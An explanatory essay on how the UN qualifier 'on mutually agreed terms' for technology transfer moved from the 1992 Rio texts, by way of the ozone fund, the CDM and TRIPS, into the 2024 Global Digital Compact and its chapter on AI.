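# Technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" from the 1992 Rio conference to the Global Digital Compact and AI

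## The technology-transfer clauses agreed at Rio in 1992

Technology transfer means passing equipment, know-how, designs or the rights to use them to those who lack them, by sale, licence, training or gift. Developing countries have asked for it at the United Nations since the 1970s. At the UN Conference on Environment and Development in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, governments agreed that environmental technology should reach those countries on favourable terms, but "as mutually agreed". A close variant, "on mutually agreed terms", appears four times in the Global Digital Compact, the non-binding UN agreement on digital technology and artificial intelligence of September 2024. Both versions allow transfer only on conditions that the holder and the recipient accept, a limit that developing countries did not ask for.

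Diplomats argue over such phrases because the UN reuses its own language. Once every government has accepted a form of words, including on patents and money, a delegation can propose it again in a new text, and any government that objects has to explain why it accepted the wording before. One harmless example is the description of large industrial enterprises as "repositories of scarce technical skills", which developing countries used in a draft resolution of November 1989, the UN General Assembly's *Development and International Economic Co-operation* (1989). The same words appear in the resolution the General Assembly adopted a month later, and again in chapter 34 of Agenda 21, the Rio conference's action plan, published in the conference report (United Nations, 1992).

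Much of the demand for technology transfer has come from the Group of 77 (G77), a negotiating group of more than 130 developing countries that speaks jointly with China at the UN. The commitments it wins are not always binding. Treaties bind the states that ratify them and set out obligations using "shall". Declarations, resolutions and action plans record political intentions, usually using "should". The Rio conventions on climate change and biological diversity are treaties, while Agenda 21 has no legal force, as an overview in GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* points out. Governments still bargained hard over Agenda 21. The United States at first disputed even the words "political commitment at the highest level" in the preamble, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–14 June 1992* (1992).

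### The dispute before Rio

Developing countries had first sought a general rule. At the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), governments spent years negotiating an international code of conduct on the transfer of technology, which would have set common standards for the contracts under which firms sell and license technology abroad, but they never finished it. In December 1989, the UN General Assembly was still inviting the head of UNCTAD to report on consultations about the draft (*International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology*, 1989). Agenda 21 also refers to the unfinished negotiation.

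Meanwhile the G77 had extended the demand to environmental policy. In its draft of November 1989, written to set the terms of the Rio conference, it called for "unrestricted and non-commercial access" to the results of environmental research. Patent holders would have an "obligation" to ensure the transfer of environmentally sound technologies, through legal commitments to use their patented inventions in other countries. If they refused or could not, governments would turn to compulsory licensing, which allows others to use a patent without the owner's consent. A special international fund would pay for research and technology purchases.

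Little of this survived the month of bargaining that followed. The General Assembly adopted resolution 44/228 without a vote on 22 December 1989 (UN General Assembly, 1990). The resolution replaced "unrestricted and non-commercial access" with "favourable access", dropped the patent holders' duty and the compulsory licences, and left the fund as a possibility for the conference to examine. Developing countries kept a mandate for Rio to look into ways of transferring technology "including on concessional and preferential terms", meaning terms better for the recipient than market terms, and to "explore the concept of assured access" in relation to proprietary rights.

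The resolution does not include the words "as mutually agreed". They probably seemed unnecessary, since governments had promised only to study concessional terms, not to offer them.

### Agenda 21, phrase by phrase

The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) covers technology transfer in one sentence, Principle 9 of its 27 principles. Under it, states "should cooperate" to build up home-grown capacity for sustainable development, partly by enhancing "the development, adaptation, diffusion and transfer of technologies". The principle does not mention price, patents or consent. Agenda 21 gives more detail, and its paragraph 34.14(b) contains the phrase that later texts copied. That paragraph proposes, as one of Chapter 34's objectives, the transfer of environmentally sound technologies and the related know-how "on favourable terms, including on concessional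 and preferential terms, as mutually agreed".

Suppose, for example, that a company in a rich country has patented a process that uses bacteria in closed tanks to break down waste water from palm-oil mills, so that the mills can burn the methane as fuel instead of letting it escape. The company also holds the patent in a poor country with many mills, so nobody there may use the process without its permission. It charges $10 million for a national licence, but the poor country can raise only $2 million.

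The objective opens with the verbs "promote, facilitate, and finance, as appropriate". These verbs describe how governments can support a transfer, not the transfer itself, and they place no obligation on the company. The rich country's government could promote the deal by introducing the two sides, facilitate it with a tax break, or finance it by paying part of the missing $8 million. "As appropriate" lets each government decide which of these to do, and arguably whether to do any.

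"Favourable terms" presumably means favourable to the recipient, but the paragraph sets no standard for judging this. A licence at $9 million with a week's training might qualify. "Concessional and preferential terms" is more exact because it implies a comparison with the market. A licence at $2 million would count, as would a free one. The company need not make the concession itself, however. If the government pays the difference, the poor country can get a concessional price while the company still receives its full fee.

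The phrase "as mutually agreed" gives each side a veto. The company may turn down $2 million, and the poor country may turn down a licence with unwelcome conditions, such as having to buy the tanks from the same company. The phrase therefore protects recipients, but less than it protects companies, because a company that refuses a deal keeps its process while the country's rivers stay polluted. The drafters also did not specify who has to agree. Two governments could settle terms between themselves, but as long as the company owns the patent, the technology will not be transferred until the company agrees or someone overrides its rights.

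The clause ends with two things for governments to weigh, the protection of intellectual property and "the special needs of developing countries", but does not rank them. Both sides in a dispute over the mills would therefore quote it, the company's lawyers for the protection of intellectual property and the poor country's ministry for the mention of special needs.

Paragraph 34.18 lists measures that governments "should" promote, some of which go further than the objective. They include programmes to transfer technology that is publicly owned or in the public domain. For private technology, the list includes tax and other incentives for firms, money to help developing countries buy the technology, and the purchase of patents and licences "on commercial terms" for transfer "on non-commercial terms". In the example, the rich country's government would pay the company its $10 million and give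 the licence away. The Rio text thus brought back the "non-commercial" transfer that the G77 wanted in 1989, but with taxpayers paying for it instead of patent holders.

Agenda 21 also brought back compulsory licensing, with restrictions. It allows such licensing only as a measure against "the abuse of intellectual property rights", only in circumstances that existing conventions recognise, and with "equitable and adequate compensation". A refusal to work the patent would have been sufficient grounds under the G77 draft, but under Agenda 21 the poor country's government would have to argue that the company's refusal to sell at $2 million was an abuse, which is much harder. If the government succeeded, the company would have to allow local use of its patent in return for payment, but it would not have to send anyone to explain how to run the tanks.

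Paragraph 34.10 repeats the 1989 resolution's language on "assured access" almost word for word. This was the closest the resolution came to a right, and in 1992 it was still a concept to explore. The conference secretariat estimated that carrying out the whole chapter would cost $450 million to $600 million a year in grants or concessional finance from 1993 to 2000, but this was an order-of-magnitude figure that governments had not reviewed.

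### The binding clauses

Both treaties opened for signature at Rio contain technology-transfer clauses, which differ from Agenda 21 and from each other in what they omit.

| Clause | Binding | Terms of transfer | Mutual agreement | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 9 | No | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Agenda 21, paragraph 34.14(b) | No | "favourable", including "concessional and preferential" | "as mutually agreed" | Need to protect them "taking into account" |
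| Climate Convention, article 4.5 | Yes | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Biodiversity Convention, article 16.2 | Yes | "fair and most favourable", including "concessional and preferential" | "where mutually agreed" | Terms "consistent with" their adequate and effective protection |

The United Nations (1992) text of the Climate Convention dates from May, a month before the conference. Under article 4.5, the richer developed countries "shall take all practicable steps" to support the transfer of environmentally sound technologies and know-how to other countries, especially developing ones. The article has the same three verbs as Agenda 21, again followed by "as appropriate", but Agenda 21 does not use "shall". A rich government that did nothing about the palm-oil process and others like it would be in breach. But "practicable" and "as appropriate" let it choose which steps to take,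 and the duty falls on governments, so the company could go on refusing without anyone breaking the treaty. Article 4.3 also requires developed countries to pay the "agreed full incremental costs" of developing countries' climate measures, including technology transfer. These are the extra costs beyond what developing countries would otherwise have spent. The word "agreed" limits this obligation, because the recipient must first settle the sum with the treaty's funding body.

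Under article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" how far developed countries deliver the finance and technology they promised. This can be read as a condition, so that developing countries need not perform without the technology, or as a forecast. The US State Department took the second view of a matching provision in the Biodiversity Convention, describing the link as noted "as a factual matter" in a report printed in the U.S. Senate's *Convention on Biological Diversity* (1993). On either reading, developing countries can cite article 4.7 when others criticise their record, but it does not get them a licence for the technology.

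The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 16. Access to and Transfer of technology* is more generous to developing countries than Agenda 21, but also more protective of patents. Parties undertake to "provide and/or facilitate" the transfer of relevant technologies, and developing countries are to receive them on "fair and most favourable terms", including "concessional and preferential terms where mutually agreed". Read grammatically, "where mutually agreed" applies only to the concessional terms, so fair and most favourable terms would be due whether or not the technology's owner agreed. The next sentence requires that transfers of patented technology respect "adequate and effective protection" of the patents, whereas Agenda 21 uses the weaker phrase "taking into account".

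Article 16.3 covers countries that supply genetic resources, the plants, animals and microbes from which firms develop products. If the bacteria in the company's tanks had been taken from the poor country's soil under the convention, the rich country would have to take measures aimed at giving the poor country access to the process, again "on mutually agreed terms". The poor country would at least have something to trade, because under article 15 a foreign firm can get genetic resources only on mutually agreed terms and with the supplying country's prior informed consent. The phrase protects whichever side holds what the other wants, and in article 15 that is often a developing country.

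Each of the four clauses in the table includes both concessional terms and mutual agreement, or neither. It looks as if the concession was granted in exchange for the qualifier. Four clauses cannot prove this, but reports from the time are consistent with it. Raghavan (1992), in *Earth Summit*, a dispatch from Rio sympathetic to developing countries, wrote that the United States and some other industrialised countries had been "stoutly resisting" concessional and preferential terms in all three negotiations: on climate, on biodiversity and for the conference itself. (His quotation from article 16 stops just before "where mutually agreed", which makes the concession look larger than it was.) Weissman (1992), in *Summit Games*, also listed technology transfer among the subjects on which the United States took a hard line.

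The United States refused to sign the Biodiversity Convention at Rio, the only country to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Reverses Bush's Rejection of Environmental Pact*. President George H. W. Bush (1992), in his *Address to the United Nations Conference on Environment and Development*, told the delegates that the treaty "threatens to retard biotechnology and undermine the protection of ideas", and that its financing scheme would not work. He had just signed the Climate Convention, whose transfer clause mentions neither concessional terms nor patents. BioWorld reported that two American biotechnology associations had asked him to have the sections they objected to removed or to stay out of the treaty, because they feared that "most favorable terms" could mean transfer at no cost.

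The Clinton administration signed the convention in June 1993. To resolve the grammatical ambiguity, the State Department then recommended that the United States ratify it with a formal understanding that "fair and most favorable terms" means terms "voluntarily agreed to by all parties to the transaction". The department added that the convention gives no basis for using compulsory licences to make private companies transfer technology. On this reading, all parties to a transfer, including the patent owner, must agree to its terms, whether or not they are concessional.

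### For and against an obligation

Developing countries' first argument was about responsibility. In resolution 44/228, all governments had accepted that most current pollution originates in developed countries, which therefore "have the main responsibility for combating such pollution". In Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, the developed countries acknowledged their responsibility in view of the pressures they put on the global environment and "the technologies and financial resources they command". If a country that did little of the damage must install cleaner equipment for everyone's benefit and is charged the full price, it pays firms in the polluting countries in order to help clean up those countries' pollution.

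The other complaint was about price. A patent lets its owner charge more than it could if it had competitors, and trade negotiators were then drafting worldwide rules on intellectual property that, in Raghavan's words, provided for "global monopolies for the rights holders". But letting one more country use a process doesn't stop anyone else from using it. If the palm-oil mills could never have paid $10 million, a cheap licence costs the company little in lost sales and keeps the methane out of the atmosphere.

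Developed countries answered that governments could not hand over technology they did not own. Most of the technology in question belonged to firms, which had paid for the research expecting to earn the money back. A rule that let buyers take the results at a price they chose would leave less technology to transfer in later years, perhaps least of all for problems that mainly affect poor countries, where profits are already low. The State Department also held that weak patent protection hurts the country that adopts it, since foreign firms then keep their products and joint ventures away. Compulsion also works badly for know-how, because a compulsory licence lets others use a patented process but does not oblige the company's employees, who know how to make it work, to teach anyone.

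The two cases conflict over compulsory licensing, but elsewhere they leave more room for agreement than the rhetoric of 1992 suggested. The argument from ownership does not apply to technology that governments hold. The argument from incentives does not count against buying licences at the market price and giving them away, since the inventor consents and is paid in full. The parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals had already set up a fund to meet developing countries' costs. It is still unsettled whether taxpayers in rich countries will cover the cost, and for how many processes. Among the Rio texts, the Climate Convention contains a duty to provide finance and Agenda 21 encourages it, but none states a sum that any government had promised to pay.

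## What the clauses delivered, and how they entered UN digital texts, 1992 to 2023

The Rio texts did not specify how much rich countries would pay for technology transfer. The Montreal Protocol, an older environmental treaty, had both a transfer clause and a fund to pay for transfers, and no later clause has matched its record.

### The Montreal Protocol and its fund

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, obliges countries to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. China and India stayed out at first, partly because they did not know who would pay for the substitutes or whether foreign companies would provide the technology. In response, governments agreed on amendments in London in June 1990.

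One amendment, reproduced in the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) text *Article 10A*, requires each party to take "every practicable step" to get the best available substitutes to developing countries quickly and "under fair and most favourable conditions". It does not mention mutual agreement, which applied to the funding instead. A month earlier, in UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), the head of UNEP had proposed a fund to cover "all agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of switching to the substitutes. A developing country that missed its targets because money or technology had not arrived could notify the other parties, and nobody could start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had considered the matter.

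The resulting Multilateral Fund approved $4.49 billion between 1991 and 2025, and by June 2026 it had backed 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. Those countries have completely phased out CFCs, halons and three other ozone-depleting substances. An earlier report, Multilateral Fund (2025), put the total eliminated at 498,605 tonnes, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone, compared with the 488,766 tonnes expected from the approved projects.

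These are the fund's own figures, and not all of the money bought technology. About $520 million went to the sector that produces the chemicals, where typical costs include compensating factories for closing. The ban also helped, because once every country had to stop using CFCs, the companies that made substitutes had customers worldwide and good reason to sell to them.

Technology owners did not always sell on terms the buyer would accept. In the 1990s Indian producers wanted to make HFC-134a, a replacement for the CFC used in refrigerators. One foreign owner of the process reportedly asked for $25 million, while the Indian side thought $8 million at most was reasonable. The alternatives offered were a joint venture controlled by the foreign company or limits on exports. Article 10A did not settle the matter because, like the Climate Convention's transfer clause, it binds only governments.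 The fund's current rules for phasing down HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, cover patents, designs and royalties, but in manufacturing only "when necessary and cost-effective". The fund can therefore pay an owner's price or refuse one it thinks too high.

### The climate treaties

The 1992 Climate Convention had a binding transfer clause but no equivalent of the ozone fund's list of chemicals and deadlines. In 2010 its parties set up a Technology Mechanism, made up of a policy committee and the Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN), which gives developing countries technical help on request. Under Article 10 of the 2015 Paris Agreement, the mechanism also serves that treaty, and the parties committed to "strengthen cooperative action on technology development and transfer". The article does not mention concessional terms, mutual agreement or patents. It provides for financial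 support but does not specify an amount.

By August 2026 the centre had received 536 requests from 117 countries, according to its draft annual report, CTCN (2026). It had processed 462 and completed 170. The most common requests were for information and decision-making tools, followed by feasibility studies and sector road maps. Recent projects include a study of ocean energy for Papua New Guinea and a green hydrogen road map for Cambodia. Such studies and road maps help a country choose a technology, but it still has to buy the equipment.

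The centre has raised $134.93 million since 2014, slightly more than the ozone fund has approved in an average year. It expected to spend $9.7 million in 2026. The comparison with the ozone fund is a little unfair, since developing countries also get climate money from much larger funds, and part of the centre's job is to help them apply. In March 2026 one of these funds, the Green Climate Fund, approved a $96.6 million project, which the centre had helped prepare, to lend to farmers in Kenya.

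Such successes are rare, however. Consultants from Ernst & Young examined the centre's work from 2021 to 2025 for the Climate Convention (UNFCCC) in the *Report on the third independent review of the effective implementation* (2026). They called the limited budget "the central challenge". Users were fairly satisfied, rating the help 3.2 out of 4, but some of it arrived when the country no longer needed it. The centre's efforts to match countries with technology suppliers typically ended with an introduction.

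Another climate arrangement, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, had no transfer clause but moved more equipment. Projects that cut emissions in developing countries earned credits, which rich countries could count towards their emissions targets. Project developers had to describe the technology they would use, and researchers checked these descriptions to see how much of it came from abroad.

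*The Contribution of the Clean Development Mechanism under the Kyoto Protocol* (UNFCCC, 2010) covered 4,984 projects in 81 countries and found technology transfer in 30% of them, which accounted for 48% of the expected emission cuts. The documents for another 24% of projects did not indicate whether transfer was involved. A survey suggested that it was in about 60% of those, which would raise the total to 44%. *Technology transfer in the CDM* (Murphy, Kirkman and colleagues, 2013) later examined 3,949 registered projects and put the share at 39% or more.

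In *Technology transfer under the Clean Development Mechanism*, Das (2011) applied her own definition of transfer to the first 1,000 registered projects and judged the mechanism's contribution "minimal" at best. The disagreement is probably over what should count as transfer. Most developers used the term to mean equipment or knowledge that was new to the country. By that measure, buying German turbines at full price for a wind farm counts as a transfer, even if nobody locally learns to build one. The developing countries at Rio had asked for considerably more than the chance to buy equipment.

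### The duty to the poorest countries

Since 1995, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, has set minimum standards of patent protection for WTO members. Developing countries regarded technology transfer as part of what they got in return. Under article 66.2, developed members "shall provide incentives to enterprises and institutions in their territories" to encourage transfer to the least developed countries (LDCs), those the UN lists as the poorest. This duty is binding and is not subject to mutually agreed terms. But it only requires governments to offer incentives, so a government whose tax break attracts no companies can still argue that it has complied.

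In *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, Moon (2008) reviewed all 56 reports that governments filed under the article from 1999 to 2007. She found 292 separate programmes, of which 90 were aimed at LDCs in the WTO. Of those 90, 64 were also technical and involved a transfer of skills, knowledge or technology, which is 22% of all the programmes.

Her definition was generous, covering scholarships in technical fields and some support for primary schools. Some of the remaining entries had little to do with the article. Spain reported a database of Spanish-language patents for Latin America, where no Spanish-speaking country is an LDC. Ireland stated that it was not involved in technology transfer. Only Sweden linked a particular programme to article 66.2, so most of the list may have been aid that governments would have given anyway.

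Moon acknowledged that the reports cannot show how much technology moved. They have since become longer, and van Weelde, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reflection on the implementation of Decision on Implementation of Article 66.2*, reviewed 708 programmes for 2018 to 2020 alone. A longer list does not show that governments are doing anything extra, and Moon's 2011 update, *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs*, again found little evidence that they were. The poorest countries have at least given up less in return than it might seem, because the WTO has repeatedly postponed the date from which they must apply most of TRIPS.

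### Money, a short list, or the wording

| Arrangement | Duty | Money | Technologies | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, article 10A | Binding, on "fair and most favourable conditions" | $4.49 billion approved, 1991 to 2025 | Substitutes for listed chemicals | CFCs and halons gone from developing countries |
| Climate Technology Mechanism (CTCN) | Binding, terms not stated | $135 million raised since 2014 | Anything that cuts emissions or helps countries adapt | 170 requests completed |
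| Clean Development Mechanism | None | Value of the credits | Anything that earns credits | Transfer in 30% to 44% of projects |
| TRIPS, article 66.2 | Binding, incentives only | No sum set | Any | 22% of reported programmes qualified |

Strong wording was not enough to ensure transfer. Article 66.2 uses "shall" and has no mutual-agreement qualifier, yet it did not do well. The CDM led to some transfer even though it imposed no duty to transfer. Article 10A has the most favourable wording of the four, which may have contributed to its results. But when an owner and a buyer disagreed about the price of HFC-134a technology, that wording did not get the buyer a licence.

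Money explains more, and it probably worked as well as it did because the list of technologies was short. The ozone fund's committee knows which chemical a factory is giving up and roughly what the replacement costs, so it can set funding limits in advance, such as $13.76 for each kilogram of HFCs that a maker of household refrigerators stops using. Nobody could set such limits for "environmentally sound technologies" in general. A short list also lets donors see where their commitment ends. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of the money, the short list and the ban on CFCs, and it is possible that none of the three would have worked alone.

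To explain the weak results, developed countries repeated their argument from Rio that companies own most of the technology. A proposal by the LDC Group (2018) recorded the claim of some developed WTO members that they could hardly ensure transfer when technology was "the subject of private contracts and rights". On this view, technology moves when companies sell equipment, license patents and build factories abroad, and it has moved much further that way than through any UN clause; mobile phones, for example, reached most of the world's villages without one.

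The CDM data offer some support. Dechezleprêtre, Glachant and Ménière (2008), in *The clean development mechanism and the international diffusion of technologies*, studied 644 projects and found transfer 50% more likely when the project was in a subsidiary of a company from a developed country. Having an official buyer for the credits made less difference. Among Chinese projects whose documents indicated whether they used foreign technology, the share that did fell from over 90% in 2004 and 2005 to 14% in 2009 and 2010. The UNFCCC analysts attributed such declines to local suppliers taking over, and by then China was a leading exporter of the technology. The analysts also found no supplier dominant enough to restrict access or keep prices unduly high.

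But CDM credits had value only because a treaty limited rich countries' emissions, and most of the projects were in China, India and Brazil, large economies that companies wanted to sell to anyway. Moon expected market flows to the poorest countries to be minimal without extra incentives, which was the reason for article 66.2. The argument from markets is therefore strong for countries with customers and engineers but weak for the countries that most needed a clause.

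### From environmental to digital technology

Both Rio phrases remained in use despite this mixed record, but governments dropped the one on concessional terms when they turned to digital technology. This may be because developing countries had based their claim to such terms at Rio largely on pollution that rich countries had caused, and they had no equivalent argument about computers.

At the first part of the UN's World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), in Geneva in December 2003, governments adopted a declaration that described partnerships in research, technology transfer and manufacturing as "crucial" for building capacity, and attached no terms to them. At the second part, in Tunis in November 2005, they called for the transfer of technology, including information and communication technologies, "on mutually agreed terms". In the main Rio clauses, this qualifier had limited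 a call for favourable or concessional terms. The Tunis text made no such call, so a sale at the full market price would satisfy it.

Money was scarce too. Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, had campaigned for a Digital Solidarity Fund to pay for equipment and connections in poor countries. Governments at Tunis welcomed the fund, but contributions to it were voluntary.

Ten years later, governments used both versions in the 2030 Agenda, the UN development programme that contains the Sustainable Development Goals. Target 17.7 covers environmentally sound technologies and repeats the Rio formula in full: "on favourable terms, including on concessional and preferential terms, as mutually agreed". It is weaker than Agenda 21 in one respect, because governments are only to "promote" transfer, whereas in 1992 they were to "promote, facilitate, and finance" it.

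Target 17.6 covers science, technology and innovation in general, including digital technology. It asks countries to enhance cooperation and access, and to "enhance knowledge-sharing on mutually agreed terms". It does not use the word "transfer" or mention favourable prices. Read strictly, "on mutually agreed terms" applies to knowledge-sharing and not to access, so a developing country could argue that access should improve whether or not a company agrees. That would be a bold reading, since access to a company's technology normally requires the company's consent.

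In the earlier example of the palm-oil mills, software that controls the waste-water tanks would arguably fall under target 17.7, so the poor country could cite that UN target when asking for a discount. Software that keeps the mills' accounts would fall under target 17.6, and the country could ask only for mutually agreed terms. The UN's measures of progress reflect this difference. For target 17.7, it counts funding for environmentally sound technologies in developing countries. For target 17.6, it counts fixed broadband subscriptions, which can rise even if every subscriber pays full price to a foreign company.

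At a summit on science, technology and innovation in Havana in September 2023, the leaders of the Group of 77 and China adopted a declaration rejecting "technological monopolies" and other unfair practices that hold back developing countries' technological development. No developed country took part in the drafting, so the leaders did not have to bargain over this wording, but it also did not count as agreed UN language. The texts that both developed and developing countries had accepted were those of Tunis and the 2030 Agenda. In these, only the Agenda's target 17.7, on environmental technology, still contained the words "concessional and preferential".

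## The Global Digital Compact negotiations, January to September 2024

When governments began to negotiate the Global Digital Compact, the agreed UN wording on digital technology favoured the technology's owners. The UN Secretary-General had proposed a compact in his report *Our Common Agenda*, according to *Global Digital Compact*, a guide from Digital Watch, a service that monitors digital policy. On 10 October 2023, the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia as co-facilitators, according to the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Section*. Their job was to hear what governments wanted, write a draft, and revise it until no government would block it.

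### Opening positions

The G77 started with a request close to the Rio formula. On 7 February 2024, a Ugandan delegate delivering the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024) called for technology and knowledge transfer "on favorable terms for developing countries" in connection with AI governance. He also wanted governments to recognise the importance, in future global shocks, of flexibilities in intellectual property rights, meaning exceptions such as compulsory licences. He was speaking about the Pact for the Future, the broader agreement that would include the Compact as an annex.

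Three weeks later, when governments discussed an outline of the Compact itself, the G77 asked for less. It wanted the section on AI to include capacity-building and the transfer of technology and knowledge, and it wanted governments to monitor whether developing countries received them. It did not repeat the request for favourable terms or mention intellectual property.

The United States responded at the same meeting, on 29 February. According to Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024), it said that any calls for sharing or transferring technology or know-how should be "voluntary and on mutually agreed terms". The summary attributes this position to no other government. It lists China, El Salvador, Nepal, Nicaragua and Russia as asking for technology transfer, among other kinds of support. Digital Watch's machine-generated report of the session, *Global Digital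 Compact* (2024), gives the US position more briefly, as that technology sharing "should be voluntary". Both are paraphrases, so the exact words may not be the American delegate's, but they agree on the substance. The United States had not raised technology transfer in its earlier written contribution, although it wanted the section on AI to preserve "economic incentives to innovate".

The two conditions in the US formula, "voluntary" and "mutually agreed", overlap because a deal that both sides accept is normally voluntary. But a side under pressure may accept terms it would otherwise refuse. For example, a country might let a foreign software company sell there only if it forms a joint venture with a local firm and shares its source code. If the company signs, the terms are mutually agreed, but it can still complain that it had no real choice. American officials had for years accused China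 of obtaining technology in this way, which may be why they wanted both conditions.

### The wording on transfer

The co-facilitators circulated their zero draft on 1 April and revised it three times before the summer break.

| Text (2024) | Mentions of technology transfer | "on mutually agreed terms" | "voluntary" | Money for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | 3 | 1 | 1 | Fund with a $100 million target |
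| Rev. 1, May | 3 | 3 | 0 | Fund with an initial $100 million |
| Rev. 2, 26 June | 3 | 3 | 0 | Fund, no sum |
| Rev. 3, 11 July | 4 | 4 | 0 | "Financing options" |
| Final text, 22 September | 4 | 4 | 0 | "Voluntary" financing options |

The zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) included both conditions that the United States wanted, but only in paragraph 17, where the co-facilitators wrote that good laws and policies support investment and "the voluntary transfer of digital technologies on mutually agreed terms". The other two mentions of technology transfer had no conditions. Paragraph 16 counted technology transfers as part of digital access, and in paragraph 19(c) governments would commit to promoting "knowledge-sharing and technology transfer initiatives" by 2030.

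On 5 April the G77 objected to the "excessive caveating of technology transfer language", although only one of the three mentions of technology transfer carried both qualifying phrases. It named both phrases and said that this went beyond the 2030 Agenda and was "unacceptable to the Group".

The complaint was right that "voluntary" went beyond the 2030 Agenda, since the word appears in neither of the Agenda's two targets on technology. But "on mutually agreed terms" is in target 17.6, and target 17.7 has the Rio version of the phrase. The G77 could have replied that target 17.6 applies it only to knowledge-sharing, but that would not have helped much. In February the group had asked for the Compact to build on the WSIS outcomes from Geneva and Tunis, and at Tunis governments had attached the same phrase to the transfer of digital technology.

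The group could have made a better argument by pointing out that Target 17.7 at least pairs the mutual-agreement qualifier with favourable and concessional terms, while paragraph 17 of the zero draft, like the Tunis text, had only the qualifier.

In Rev. 1, the May draft reproduced in *Global Digital Compact* (Teleanu, 2024), the co-facilitators dropped "voluntary" but attached "on mutually agreed terms" to all three mentions of transfer. This looks like a compromise in which each side got its way on one of the two phrases. The draft does not record who proposed the change. It fits what the United States had asked for in February, though other governments may have wanted it too.

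Judged by the number of qualifiers, the G77 came out of this worse off, but it did not protest in public. On 16 May it thanked the co-facilitators for cutting more than 70 pages, presumably a compilation of governments' amendments, to 13. It noted that they had included several of its key points and said it would have to examine the draft more closely. One addition it probably liked was a principle that bringing everyone into the digital economy means tackling "existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power".

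The practical loss was also small. Under paragraph 19(c) of the zero draft, the poor country's ministry could have asked the rich country's government for a programme to transfer the palm-oil mills' accounting software, without conceding that the software company had a say. But that government would only have had to promote "initiatives", which the company could have ignored. After Rev. 1, the company's lawyers could also cite the paragraph.

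On 5 April the G77 had also asked for the means of implementation, the UN's term for finance, technology transfer and capacity-building, to run through every part of the Compact. In Rev. 2, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) of 26 June, the co-facilitators added a sentence to the introduction saying that closing digital divides would require "adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation". Two weeks later, in Rev. 3, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), they replaced that sentence with a new principle, 8(l). Under it, governments will "enhance partnerships" so that developing countries get "the required means of implementation", including technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms".

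Developing countries gained something from the exchange, because in 8(l) governments say that they will act, whereas the deleted sentence only described a need. The principle also applies to the whole Compact, much as the G77 had asked. However, the action governments promise is to enhance partnerships, and the principle does not specify who decides what is "required". The loss of "predictable" probably mattered most, because a ministry can hire engineers and sign contracts when it knows how much money is coming over five years, but not when it has only been promised partnerships.

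The co-facilitators put Rev. 3 to governments on 11 July under a silence procedure, by which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. At least one state evidently objected, because the co-facilitators were still working to finalise the text on 22 August. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, commented on Rev. 3 at a UN consultation that day and welcomed their continued work (CCIA, 2024).

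The drafts do not identify the objectors, but the later changes give little reason to think that technology transfer was the main problem. In the final text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments reworded the principle on the roles of companies and civil society, which comes just before 8(l), but changed 8(l) itself only by adding a comma. They also kept the qualifier in paragraphs 18, 19 and 21(f), so if a government broke the silence over technology transfer, it gained nothing by doing so.

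### The chapter on AI

The G77 asked for technology transfer in the AI chapter in February and again in April. None of the four drafts included it in that chapter, and neither does the final text (paragraphs 50 to 63). The co-facilitators offered alternatives, some of which were later removed.

One was benefit-sharing. The zero draft's AI chapter, which Teleanu also reproduces, would have governments form "international partnerships on capacity-building and benefits-sharing of AI". The term is familiar from the Biodiversity Convention, under which countries that supply genetic resources are supposed to get a share of what others gain from them. The co-facilitators did not define it for AI, but it could mean a similar bargain, with data in place of plants and microbes. Colombia had already asked in February for a fair distribution of the benefits from data, according to Digital Watch's summary.

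Rev. 1 no longer included benefit-sharing in its AI chapter. A weaker provision appeared in Rev. 3, in the chapter on data, which set up a working group on data governance whose recommendations "may include" considerations of "sharing the benefits of data". A developing country whose hospital records helped to train a medical AI system could raise benefit-sharing in the working group, but it could not cite an agreed principle that it was owed anything.

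The AI fund shrank more gradually. The zero draft proposed a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development, with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. Even that was less than the ozone fund approves in an average year. Contributions would have been voluntary from the start. The fund would have supported training, data sets and computing capacity, although the computing was for applying existing AI models to local data, not for building new ones.

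Rev. 1 kept the $100 million. In Rev. 2 the co-facilitators removed the sum and asked the Secretary-General to consult possible contributors and report within 12 months. In Rev. 3 they also removed the fund and only invited the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options" for the General Assembly to consider. They changed a call for more "public and private investment" in AI capacity-building into one for investment "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy". The final text added that the options should be "voluntary".

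This may have happened because rich countries did not want to pay. The United States had said in February that it did not support mandating new institutions. But the G77 also had reservations. It said on 5 April that governments should consider new mechanisms only if they filled gaps or reinforced existing arrangements, and it mentioned the UN's shortage of cash. Neither statement was about the fund in particular.

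Other proposals besides the fund also lost their figures. Rev. 2 still had targets for entry-level broadband to cost less than 2% of the average income of the poorest 40% of a country's people, and for 80% of people to have basic digital skills. Rev. 3 replaced these with subscriptions "accessible to the widest section of the population" and basic skills "for as many as possible". Governments seem to have been reluctant to accept figures in general, though a target of 50% more financing for development data remained.

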